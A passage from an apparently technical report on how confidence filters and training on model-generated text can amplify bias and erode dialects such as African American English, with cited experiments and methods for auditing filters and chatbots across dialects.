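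One example is a set of photographs of women who work in health care. Two thirds are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which are which. A program that maximizes accuracy tags every woman "nurse". A program that samples its tags from the proportions it has learned tags a random two thirds "nurse" and the rest "doctor".

For example, the first dataset has 900 photos, 600 of them tagged "nurse", and the program tags 900 more. If it always picks the most likely tag, 1,500 of the 1,800 photos in the combined set are tagged "nurse", or 83%. If it samples its tags instead, the share stays near 67%. Sampling keeps the share stable but is less accurate. It is right only 56% of the time ($\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}$), compared with 67% for always picking the most likely tag.

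A confidence filter can cancel the benefit of sampling. The sampled "doctor" tags all have a probability of about 0.33 and the "nurse" tags 0.67, so any cut-off between the two discards every "doctor". The developer then ends up with the same training data as a program that always picks the most likely label. Majority voting over sampled answers has the same effect.

Taori and Hashimoto turn the idea into a bound. Suppose that whatever data the model learns from, the bias of its outputs differs from the bias of that data by at most $\delta$. They call this consistent calibration. Unlike the calibration of confidence scores, it concerns only the mix of outputs. Each round adds $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ with model labels. The model's bias then never differs from that of the original human data by more than

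$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The long-run case shows where the formula comes from. Let $b$ be the model's excess bias after many rounds. A fraction $k/(m+k)$ of the data now carries that excess, and the human part carries none, so the data as a whole has an excess of $\frac{k}{m+k}b$. The model adds at most $\delta$ to it:

$$b \;\le\; \frac{k}{m+k}\,b + \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b \;\le\; \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

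With one human example for every four generated ones, $m = 1$ and $k = 4$, so the limit is $5\delta$. If the model exaggerates by two percentage points each time it trains, the total can't exceed ten points, however many rounds it runs. With equal numbers of human and generated examples, the limit is four points. With no new human examples, there is no limit because the formula divides by zero.

The proof assumes that $\delta$ doesn't grow with the dataset, that new human labels keep the original mix, and that the same kinds of photos keep arriving in the same proportions. A filter that removes AAE questions breaks the last assumption. The bound can therefore limit how far a model's answers drift on a fixed set of questions, but it can't rule out the fall from 10% to 2% in the previous calculation, where the filter removes the questions.

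### How far real loops drifted

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks. The first used computer-generated images of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images the model labeled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points with four generated labels for every human one, and by 0.3 points when the two were equal in number. The classifier was accurate and behaved much like a sampler, so $\delta$ was small. Its accuracy also improved as the dataset grew.

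The second task was to describe what people in a photograph are doing and who they are. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities such as cooking, where women appear in 60% to 80% of the pictures. Women made up 70% of the people in this part of the dataset, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. That makes $\delta$ about 20 points and the limit 100 points, which is too large to rule out any change. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time with four generated labels per human label, and 95% with equal numbers of each. In activities where men were the majority, the predictions became more male.

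In the third task, GPT-2 learned to finish sentences from training data with four generated examples for every human one. Taori and Hashimoto compared sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, exceeding the bound. They attribute this to beam search having no guarantee of consistent calibration.

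About 23% of the human continuations in that task were toxic, compared with 14.5% of those from the first models. By the end, the rate was still 14.5% with sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. Beam search prefers common text, and toxic continuations were less common than non-toxic ones, so it made them rarer. It could do the same to dialect text, because the mechanism doesn't depend on what the text says.

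### Rare forms can vanish without any bias

Repeated self-training can eliminate a rare expression even if the model samples perfectly. Suppose an AAE expression occurs in one sentence out of 10,000, and a model reproduces this frequency exactly. If the model writes 10,000 sentences for the next round, the chance that none of them contains the expression is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or 37%. A successor trained only on those sentences may never use it again. If every later model copies the frequency in its own training data just as exactly, an expression that disappears can't return, and the chance that it has disappeared after five rounds is about 73%. Its average frequency across all cases doesn't change, because where it survives it has, on average, become more common.

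Researchers call the general process model collapse. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) define it as a shift in a model's output, driven by the gradual loss of low-probability events when models train on the output of earlier models. They cite experiments by Guo and colleagues in which generated text became less varied in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning over successive generations. They also cite studies by Gerstgrasser, Kazdan and others which found that keeping enough human data in the training set can prevent or weaken collapse.

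The calculation above is too pessimistic for a large model that learned the expression in pretraining and only fine-tunes on its own text, because fine-tuning doesn't erase everything the model knew. The calculation is more accurate for a model that developers train from scratch on a web full of generated text.

Model collapse and bias amplification are easy to confuse because both leave less minority text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them in *Bias Amplification*. In a simulation, they fitted a statistical model round after round by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. The estimates drifted when each example had a weight derived from the previous model's density, but not when every example counted equally.

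A graded confidence filter also weights examples by the model's own probability, so this is the theoretical result closest to the subject. Suppose a model gives 60% of its answers in one form and 40% in another, and the developer weights each answer by the model's probability for its form. The first form's share of the total weight is then $0.6^2 / (0.6^2 + 0.4^2)$, or 69%. If the next model reproduces that mix and the developer weights its answers in the same way, the share rises to about 83%, and another round raises it to 96%. Without the weights, it stays at 60%, apart from chance.

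Wang and colleagues also measured drift in a real model, GPT-2, but for political leaning rather than dialect. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then generated a synthetic version of each article, and the next model was trained only on those. A separate classifier labeled each article's leaning.

Before any fine-tuning, 48% of GPT-2's articles were centrist, 47% were right-leaning, and the rest were left-leaning. After training on the balanced human articles, the right-leaning share was 54%, and it peaked at 68% in the sixth synthetic generation. The centrist share held steady at around 35%, so almost all of the additional right-leaning articles replaced left-leaning ones, which were the smallest group from the beginning. In the main runs, Wang and colleagues generated text deterministically,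 which is less stable than sampling according to Taori and Hashimoto.

The text also got worse, and by the tenth generation much of it was incoherent. To test whether this decline and the political drift were the same problem, Wang and colleagues kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round. This limited both when the starting data was balanced, but it didn't prevent the drift when the first model had trained only on centrist articles. This is good evidence that the two problems can occur separately. It also qualifies the advice to retain human data, because a retained set without AAE may keep the text fluent but can't bring AAE back.

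The paper's other argument is weaker. It reports 553 neurons in GPT-2 whose weights changed in step with the model's political leaning, and only one whose weights changed in step with text quality. Different causes for the changes in political leaning and text quality would explain this gap, but so would a quality measure too crude to match the behaviour of any single neuron.

### A gender gap that grew before other scores fell

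Proskurina and colleagues tested whether a social bias grows while a model still appears to work well. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 27,752 short professional biographies divided equally among 28 occupations. They first trained the model on these human-written biographies, then trained it for five rounds on synthetic ones it generated.

The experiments varied how the model was retrained and how the synthetic biographies were generated. In the recursive version, training continued on the same model from round to round, so its changes accumulated. In the iterative version, each round restarted from the same earlier model, and only the training text was new. For seeded biographies, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. For few-shot biographies, it was given three real examples and wrote a new biography from scratch.

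To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies it hadn't seen and asked it to choose between the right occupation and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each of the 28 occupations, they took the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies. They then calculated an overall gender gap, the square root of the average squared difference, which the table shows in percentage points. The last column shows the final score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The model scored 42.1% at the start.

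| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – | 34.6% |
| Recursive, seeded | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Recursive, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Iterative, seeded | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
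| Iterative, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

In the recursive seeded runs, the average gap grew from 13.2 to 19.4 points. The loop mostly exaggerated existing associations, and some of the changes were very large. At the start, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses, and by the fifth round the difference was 43 points. It recognised male attorneys more often than female attorneys, and that difference grew from 21 points to 49.

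The model trained only on human-written text also lost more than seven points on MMLU, but its gender gap didn't grow. Repeated training on a narrow set of biographies therefore explains the loss of general knowledge but not the wider gender gap, which appeared only when the training text was synthetic.

In the recursive few-shot runs, the gap rose to 18.8 and then returned to about 13, more likely because the model broke down than because it recovered. The final MMLU score of 24.6% is what guessing would give on questions with four options, and accuracy on the occupations had fallen from 80% to 72%. The gap for attorneys fell from 44 points in the second round to 0.2 in the fifth, but a model that gives the same answer for every attorney would also show no gender gap, whether or not the answer was right. For teachers and personal trainers, the gap was still wide at the end.

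Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does, which they call fairness collapse. The first round of the iterative seeded runs supports this conclusion best, because the gap rose by more than four points while MMLU didn't move. The recursive seeded runs support it less well, because the biggest jump in the gap came in the fourth round, after MMLU had already dropped from 42% to 36%. The figures also swing by three or four points between neighbouring rounds, so the order of events in any one row could be partly chance.

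Perplexity on the training text, a common measure, gave a misleading impression of steady progress. It improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the recursive seeded runs, but Proskurina and colleagues computed it on each round's own data, and a model easily predicts text like its own.

The experiment used no confidence filter, and its groups were men and women. It shows that training on a model's own text can widen a gap without any filter, so a study of filtering needs an unfiltered run for comparison. Filtering might widen the gap further by removing less typical biographies, or narrow it by removing bad ones. Proskurina and colleagues say that filtering could change the results substantially and that larger models may behave differently.

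### The missing test on dialects

None of these experiments measured the effect on dialect speakers. A direct test would filter a mix of standard and dialect text by a model's confidence, train a new model on what is left, and evaluate that model on both varieties. A brief search found no experiment that does all three, although a more thorough search might.

The closest work is on Arabic. *Zero-Resource Multi-Dialectal Arabic Natural Language Understanding* (2021) starts with models whose human-labeled training data is all in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. It uses these models to label dialect text and adds their confident predictions to the training data. Self-training improved results on dialect text in tasks such as finding names and detecting sarcasm. *Self-Training Pre-Trained Language Models for Zero- and Few-Shot Multi-Dialectal Arabic Sequence Labeling* (2021) reports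 similar gains in finding names and tagging parts of speech.

Self-training has also improved dialect speech recognition. *End-to-end Jordanian dialect speech-to-text self-supervised learning framework* (2026) started from 12.5 hours of transcribed speech and added unlabelled recordings in five batches of 2.5 hours each. The word error rate fell by 5% compared with the base model.

These results contradict any claim that confidence-based self-training always harms dialects, but the developers had sought out dialect data. When the unlabelled pool contains only dialect text, a filter can't shift the mix towards the standard variety, because there are no standard examples to select. It can still favour the dialect sentences that look most like the standard, and a single accuracy figure for the dialect wouldn't show that. The filter can shift the mix when it applies one cut-off to a pool that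 mixes standard and dialect text and nobody has labelled the dialects.

Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, describe a way for Google to avoid that situation. They trained a classifier to recognise AAE from sound. Before self-training began, they used its output and rough location data to pick likely AAE recordings out of a large collection of untranscribed voice queries.

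Some dialect researchers think the danger is serious enough to act on without waiting for a direct test. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, argues that language models can speed up the making of dialect dictionaries and text collections but can also erode the dialects themselves. Zaghouani calls the second effect prestige drift, the step-by-step replacement of dialect forms with their standard equivalents. For example, a model writing Tunisian Arabic might mark the future with the standard "sawfa" where a Tunisian would say "besh". One such swap looks harmless, and a reader may not notice it, but the swaps add up if the text is used to train the next model.

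This account explains how a dialect could fade without an obvious failure in any single round. It rests partly on research into model collapse, which found that rare events disappear first, and on the assumption that these are often the words and constructions that set a dialect apart. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, because a feature such as leaving out "is" may be rare in a web-wide collection but very frequent within AAE text. A model that keeps any AAE at all would probably keep that feature longer than a rare word.

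Zaghouani recommends that human text remain the main material of any dialect collection and suggests capping synthetic text at, for example, 20%. Zaghouani ran no experiments and proposed the figure as a precaution. Taori and Hashimoto's bound shows roughly what such a cap could achieve. If a fifth of each round's new data is synthetic, $m = 4$ and $k = 1$, and the limit on drift is $1.25\delta$, a quarter of the limit when four fifths is synthetic. Zaghouani says that the framework can't quantify the risk for any particular model or dialect, and calls for studies that follow dialect features through successive versions of a dataset.

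## How to audit a filter and the model trained on it

An auditor has to measure how many correct answers a filter rejects in each dialect, and then how the next model's performance changes for each dialect's speakers. A few hundred matched questions can be enough to measure the rejections. Measuring the effect on the next model takes thousands of questions and at least two training runs.

### From matched questions to a retrained model

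The audit starts with questions written in both SAE and AAE, like the two versions of John's problem. If the auditor compared SAE textbook problems with AAE forum posts, a gap in scores could come from differences in subject or length. Each question should also have a third version, reworded in SAE. Many test questions come from public benchmarks, and a model that saw the original wording in training may be more confident about it than about any rewrite. If the SAE rewording lowers the score as much as the AAE version does, dialect isn't the cause.

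Next, the auditor establishes which answers are right without using the model. For arithmetic, an answer key is enough. The model's majority vote can't replace the key, because it would mark a correct minority answer as wrong and the audit would miss the false rejection. Free-text answers have to be judged by people who speak the dialect. For labels such as "offensive", which have no agreed key, the auditor can report how many of each rater group's labels the filter removes, but can't call the removals false rejections.

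The auditor then runs the filter on every version and records the model's answer, whether it was right, the score and the filter's decision. Anyone can use the raw scores to recalculate the result for a different cut-off. A pipeline that filters questions first and answers later needs a record for each stage, because an AAE question dropped at the first stage never reaches the answer filter.

The auditor should also decide in advance how to count refusals and unreadable replies. Yao and colleagues counted a refusal as both wrong and rejected. In Grimbly's tests in African languages, among replies that a program could read, models were right slightly more often when they had to state a confidence (36.5%) than with the token-probability prompt (35.7%). Counting unreadable replies as wrong reversed the order, with 33.4% right for stated confidence and 35.4% for the token-probability prompt.

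The main result is the false-rejection rate for each group $g$:

$$\mathrm{FRR}_g = \frac{\text{correct answers from } g \text{ that the filter rejects}}{\text{all correct answers from } g}$$

This rate describes what the training set loses. To check whether the filter treats the same question differently in the two dialects, the auditor looks only at pairs that the model answered correctly in both versions, as in the paired handling gap. Suppose there are 400 such pairs. The filter keeps only the SAE version of 60 and only the AAE version of 30, so the gap is 30 out of 400, or 7.5 points. McNemar's test, which Lin and colleagues used to compare accuracy, ignores the pairs with the same outcome in both versions:

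$$\frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = 10$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Finally, the developer trains one model on the filtered data and another on an equally large random sample of the same pool, and the auditor tests both on new questions. The random sample is necessary because training on a model's own text can widen a gap even without a filter, as Proskurina and colleagues found for gender. Suppose the original model scores 60% in SAE and 53% in AAE, the model trained on the random sample scores 65% and 58%, and the model trained on the filtered data scores 67% and 57%. The gap is seven points for the first two models and ten for the third, so the filter added three points. If the developer can also train a model on human labels for the whole pool, the benefit ratio measures how much of the possible improvement each group received.

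| Step | What it requires | Can an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain matched questions | Speakers of both varieties | Yes |
| Establish the right answers | An answer key or human judges | Yes |
| Record scores and decisions | The filter, its cut-off and the scoring model | Only if these are public |
| Compare false-rejection rates | The records from the previous step | Yes, if the developer shares them |
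| Compare the models before and after | Access to both models | Yes, if both are available |
| Isolate the filter's effect | The training pool and a second training run | Only with open data and enough computing power |

### How many answers the audit needs

If the filter keeps a share $p_1$ of one group's correct answers and $p_2$ of the other's, the number of correct answers needed from each group is approximately

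$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so four in five audits would detect a gap of this size. An auditor needs about 80 correct answers per group to detect a gap like the one between English and Swahili on gpt-6-luna (72% against 51%), and about 1,400 to detect 70% against 65%. An audit with 80 answers per group that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of fairness, because at retention rates near 70% the margin of error on the gap is about 14 points either way.

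These numbers count only correct answers, so the auditor needs more questions than these numbers. ReDial, by Lin and colleagues, has 1,216 pairs of problems. In 2024 they measured an average pass rate of 52.9% in AAE. At that rate, ReDial would yield about 640 correct AAE answers, enough to detect a gap of about seven points but not five.

Comparing matched pairs can reduce the number of examples an audit needs. If the filter keeps only the SAE version in 10% of pairs and only the AAE version in 5%, about 470 pairs are enough to detect the five-point gap in retention rates. This reduction depends on the filter usually making the same decision about both versions. If the decisions were unrelated, the auditor would need about 1,400 pairs.

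A larger sample can reveal more differences. Yao and colleagues detected lower coverage than in English for 23 languages on gpt-6-luna with 150 requests per language, and for 45 with 1,000. They widened the margins of error to allow for 50 comparisons at once, because testing each language separately would have flagged some differences by chance. To calculate the margins, they redrew the sample of requests 10,000 times, using the same redrawn set for every language. An auditor of several dialects should also use the same redrawn set for each dialect, because versions of one question aren't independent.

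Comparing the trained models requires the most data. Detecting the three-point increase in the earlier example would take about 8,200 questions in each variety if the four scores varied independently. That estimate leaves out chance differences between training runs, so the developer should also repeat each run with a different random seed.

### When the questions are harder in one variety

If confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in AAE, a developer may reply that the questions were harder for the model in that dialect. Grimbly's results for African languages show how far an auditor can check that explanation. The main test was AfriMMLU, a set of 500 four-option exam questions that professional translators had translated into each language. Seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered every question four times, with the options in a different order each time.

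The models were only about half as accurate in the African languages as in English. The table shows how the gap in token-probability AUROC, 0.60 against 0.82 on all the questions, changes with the English questions used for comparison:

| English comparison | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 |
| Correct answers dropped at random until accuracy matches (ten models) | −0.223 |
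| Only the hardest questions, until accuracy matches | +0.015 |
| All questions, with hard ones weighted more until accuracy matches | −0.001 |
| Bands of equal English difficulty | −0.191 |

Dropping correct answers at random has little effect on AUROC, which compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. Keeping only hard questions lowers the English AUROC, because much of it comes from separating easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model has 0.9 confidence on 100 easy questions and gets 95 right, and 0.4 confidence on 100 hard ones and gets 40 right. Its AUROC over all 200 is 0.81. On the hard questions alone it is 0.5, because every answer has the same score. The English result therefore falls to the level of the African languages, which closes the gap without any improvement in those languages.

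For the last row, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten bands by the share of 5,226 other models that got the English version wrong, then compared the languages within each band. With a different measure of difficulty and other ways of weighting the bands, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained. But matching questions by their difficulty in English didn't make them equally hard in the African languages. In the four easiest bands, accuracy was 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages than in English. In the hardest band it was only one point lower, but the models did little better than guess there in any language. The bands with the biggest differences in accuracy also tended to have the biggest differences in AUROC, so Grimbly couldn't separate the effect of weaker confidence from that of harder questions.

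Grimbly calls the share of questions that a model can answer at its English error rate coverage-to-match-risk. If $r_\ell(\kappa)$ is the error rate in language $\ell$ when the model answers only its most confident share $\kappa$ of the questions, the measure is

$$\mathrm{C2MR}(\ell) = \max\{\kappa : r_\ell(\kappa) \le r_{\mathrm{English}}(1)\}$$

The average for African languages was 7.6%. Swahili had the highest figure, about 20%, and most languages were below 10%. Adjusting each model's scores to match its accuracy in each language cut the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions it could answer stayed the same because the adjustment didn't change the order of the answers. An audit of calibration alone would have shown a large improvement. Even the unchanged share overstates how well the models do, because the best cut-off is picked after seeing which answers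 were right.

The auditor should report both the raw gap between dialects, which describes what the next model loses, and the gap at equal difficulty, which helps explain the loss. Comparing AAE questions with only the hardest SAE questions could hide a real problem. Equal-difficulty comparisons should be easier to interpret for dialects than for Grimbly's languages, because the accuracy gap between SAE and AAE is much smaller. If accuracy is nearly equal within a difficulty band and AAE still has a lower AUROC, harder questions probably don't explain the difference.

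An audit should also cover more than arithmetic, because the raw gap in AUROC was only about half as large on elementary maths, where most answer options are numbers.

### Finding dialect text in a training pool

Matched questions show how a filter treats dialect text, but not how much of it the training pool contains. To measure that, an auditor has to identify dialect text among millions of documents. The usual tool is a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built from tweets, but its confidence is a poor indicator of whether a document contains the dialect. The table shows how often AAE speakers found features of the dialect when they checked text from C4 for Deas and colleagues.

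| Classifier's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share with AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was least accurate at its highest confidence scores, probably because a list of rappers' names consists almost entirely of words it associates with AAE. Real AAE sentences also contain many words that all dialects share. Multiplying the columns gives about 25,300 documents with AAE features, of which just over 300 would pass a cut-off of 0.8. That total is rough because the speakers judged only 1,054 texts. They agreed well on which texts had AAE features, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

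Mislabelled documents can hide a gap. If only 23% of the "AAE" sample is really AAE and the filter treats the rest like ordinary text, a true gap of 20 points looks like one of 4.6 points, and detecting it takes roughly 19 times as many documents. If the rest is instead spam that the filter rightly rejects, the filter looks more biased than it is.

A more accurate detector doesn't necessarily solve this, because AAE is rare in web text. Suppose one document in 1,000 is in AAE, and a detector flags all of these but also 1% of the others. In 100,000 documents, it flags 100 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only 9% of the flagged documents are in AAE. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) reports the same problem with detectors for features of other English varieties. The detectors used in the study flagged at most 2% of replies to standard English requests, yet many of their hits on ordinary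 replies and user messages were false. A detector for the missing "is" in Singaporean English was excluded because it flagged up to 51% of replies to standard English requests.

Language models aren't a dependable substitute for a detector. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could identify nine national varieties of English from conversations. Even leading models were only about 70% accurate, and none reached 40% on Canadian English. The models often mistook Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. An auditor who relied on such labels would count many dialect speakers in the standard group and so underestimate the gap.

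The safest approach is to ask contributors which dialect they speak. If that isn't possible, speakers of the dialect should check a random sample from every band of classifier scores, including the low ones, so that the auditor can correct the counts.

### Written by people, rules or models

Parallel corpora avoid the detection problem because the auditor already knows which version is in dialect, but how the dialect version was made affects the result. For ReDial, Lin and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers. For each problem, one speaker wrote the AAE version and another checked that it sounded natural. People who didn't speak AAE then checked the numbers and conditions. GPT-4o also flagged possible mistakes, and a person reviewed them before any problem was thrown out.

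When people rewrite a problem in another dialect, they change more than its grammar. For example, "encode the answer" in an SAE problem becomes "wrap it up" in an AAE version. Speakers do rephrase things this way, so such changes belong in a realistic test, but they may also make the instruction less exact. Some of the lost confidence could then come from vagueness rather than dialect.

Rules give an auditor more control, because they can add one dialect feature at a time, such as leaving out "is", to see which ones lower the score. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) describes the rule-based system behind the MultiVALUE passages in *The Dialect Tax*. Its rules cover 189 of the 235 grammatical features in eWAVE, a database that linguists compiled, and can produce 50 dialects of English. Native speakers of ten dialects judged whether the output was acceptable.

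An auditor who uses only rule-made text, though, might underestimate how many AAE questions the model gets wrong and overestimate how many a perplexity filter removes. Lin and colleagues found that even the heaviest use of AAE rules lowered accuracy less than human rewriting did. In Yang's measurements, AAE raised perplexity 3.13-fold in rule-made passages and only 1.65-fold in ReDial, although the comparison is loose because the source texts were different.

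In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate questions from 12 benchmarks into five dialects, including AAE, after showing it three examples of each. Native speakers rated 120 translations, and the average scores for meaning, fluency and formality were all at least 6.02 out of 7. But GPT-4o also judged the fluency of the whole set and was one of the models tested. The researchers also discarded translations that were too similar to the SAE original. This makes the benchmark harder, but it favors text with many dialect features, so a gap measured on it may be wider than the gap for a typical speaker.

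The results on EnDive also vary, and an average over all the tasks would hide that the gap between AAE and SAE can reverse from one task to another. DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step, scored 84.1% on grade-school maths in AAE and 90.3% in SAE. On a set of Python programming tasks, it scored higher in AAE, with 86.5% against 74.3% in SAE.

DialectLLM also uses language models, but they follow rules that native linguists checked. The linguists' frequency ratings matched eWAVE's for only 34% of grammatical features. Some earlier guidance written by models was wrong. To illustrate a rule about tense, a model had changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum", and models that followed the example learned to delete words like "yesterday", which could change the answer to a maths problem. Human judges preferred DialectLLM's text to that of earlier methods in 98.8% of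 comparisons, but the set doesn't cover AAE.

| Corpus | How the dialect text was made | Dialects | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDial | Speakers rewrote 1,216 problems | AAE | Main false-rejection test |
| Multi-VALUE | Rules insert grammatical features | 50 | Finding the features that lower scores |
| EnDive | GPT-4o translated from a few examples | 5, including AAE | False rejection in heavily marked text |
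| DialectLLM | Models applied rules that linguists had checked | 9 national varieties | Comparing scores on conversations, which have no answer key |

One way to check a translated corpus is to make a second version in the same dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares how six models labelled the sentiment of posts in Standard American English (SAE), African American English (AAE) and a back-translated AAE version. It then keeps only the posts for which a model gave both AAE versions the same label. Between 82% and 95% of the disagreement between AAE and SAE remained, so translation changes explained little of it. An auditor could apply the same check to a filter by keeping only the questions whose two AAE versions get the same decision.

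### Testing with the rules that made the training data

A developer who learns that a filter removes AAE may add synthetic AAE to the training set. If the auditor then tests with text from the same generator, the problem can appear solved when it isn't. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, demonstrated this with Korean. (A different Han wrote *Co-teaching*.)

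Han tested how far synthetic data could replace real dialect data, which Korean licences prevent researchers from sharing. Han trained copies of the same 27-billion-parameter model on either real sentence pairs or pairs made by rules that swap standard words for regional ones. Han then measured recovery, the share of the real data's benefit that the synthetic data supplied. Recovery is calculated in the same way as the benefit ratio, with real dialect data in place of full human labels.

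One score measured how well the regional words in a model's output matched the requested region. It was 0.10 before training, 0.59 after training on real data and 0.69 after training on a larger synthetic set, so the synthetic set recovered 119% of the gain from real data. This score may have favored the synthetic set, because Han found that the rules could produce every word on the scoring list. When Han instead measured how closely the output matched sentences by real speakers, recovery was 72%.

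Han then withheld a fifth of the regional words from the rules, trained another model on the same amount of data, and scored it only on the withheld words. Recovery on the score for dialect words in general was 8.1%, compared with 91.8% for a model whose rules had included them. But the new model's recovery on understanding dialect, identifying regions and matching real speakers' sentences was two to three points higher than the other model's. The word score had mostly measured whether the rules contained the words being scored.

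Han proposes reporting the overlap between the test and the generator. If $V_{\text{eval}}$ is the set of forms that the test looks for and $V_{\text{construct}}$ is the set that the generator can produce, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{|V_{\text{eval}} \cap V_{\text{construct}}|}{|V_{\text{eval}}|}$$

Han rescored the same outputs with word lists that overlapped to different degrees. Median recovery rose from −55% with no overlap to 85% with complete overlap. The −55% is unreliable, because lists with no overlap were also much worse at distinguishing the model trained on real data from the untrained one. Han used no human judges, and the main comparison relies on single training runs that shared only two-thirds of their source sentences. Those weaknesses could shift the figures by a few points but can hardly explain a drop of more than 80 points.

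An auditor checking how a filter and model handle African American English (AAE) should ask how the developer made any synthetic text. If the developer used Multi-VALUE, which inserts dialect features by rule, the main test should use human-written AAE, or at least features that the developer left out of the rules used for training. The same applies when measuring how much AAE survives a filter, because a detector that looks for the features a generator inserts will find many of them in that generator's text.

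### What an outsider can test

Outsiders seldom see a company's scores, cut-offs or training data. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes an audit that requires only the ability to send prompts to a chatbot. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works less well for some people than for others.

The auditor chooses a chatbot and collects prompts that suit its purpose, ideally from real users. Speakers of each dialect then rewrite the prompts, or a tested tool such as Multi-VALUE converts them. The auditor defines a good response for that product, because refusing to give the answer is a failure in a shopping assistant but may be right for a maths tutor. The auditor then sends all the prompts and compares the quality of the responses across dialects.

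Harvey and colleagues advise against reusing tweets, partly because few people write to a chatbot as they tweet. They also found faults in a widely used set of AAE tweets paired with SAE versions written by paid crowdworkers. The workers had instructions to fix punctuation and remove emoticons, and some also removed swear words, against the instructions. In over 10% of pairs, the AAE tweet contained more swear words than its SAE version. A gap measured on such pairs partly reflects differences in formality and profanity.

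They tried the method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, using example questions that Amazon had published. They used Multi-VALUE to convert the questions into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made less formal versions of each by removing capitals, then removing punctuation, then adding typos. This gave 720 prompts, which they entered by hand in the Amazon app. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect responses in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in Standard American English.

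Much of the trouble came from questions that left out "is". When a question about a product included the word, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108. When the question omitted it, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed 25 times out of 36, typically by searching for other jackets. The 144 prompts appear to be versions of only about six questions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be chance and gives Amazon a specific problem to fix.

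Multi-VALUE, the conversion tool, left many of the Chicano English prompts identical to the SAE ones, which makes a gap harder to find. It changed some Appalachian prompts so much that Harvey and colleagues had to generate them again. They warn that results from converted text are evidence of how a chatbot treats text in a dialect but don't directly measure how it treats the dialect's speakers.

Auditors who can't send hundreds of prompts by hand can build a copy of the chatbot from a public model and the company's hidden instructions, if they can obtain them. Harvey and colleagues copied Rufus using GPT-4o-mini and instructions posted online. The copy and the real Rufus agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty or ask for clarification. This is weaker support for the method than it looks, because two unrelated chatbots that each did either in 5% of replies would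 agree 90.5% of the time by chance.

An audit like this measures the finished product, so it can't show that a training filter caused a fault. Rufus also searches Amazon's catalogue, and that search could cause the fault with "is". An outsider can send the same prompts to each new version and see whether the gap between dialects widens, but companies change many things between versions.

Outsiders can approximate the filter more closely by measuring agreement among a chatbot's answers, which requires no access to probabilities. They can send each ReDial problem to the chatbot ten times in each dialect and count the problems for which the correct answer appears at least eight times. The difference between the dialects is an estimate of how many more problems would keep their correct answers in one dialect than in the other under an agreement filter with a cut-off of 0.8. This wouldn't work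 on Rufus, which gave the same reply every time. The developer of another chatbot may also use a different filter or none.

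## What reduces the loss

If an audit shows that a filter rejects more of one dialect's correct answers, the developer can change the filter, the text it scores, the test of correctness or the input data. Researchers have tried most of these remedies on other languages, accents or mathematics, so their effect on AAE is largely inferred.

### Filtering less

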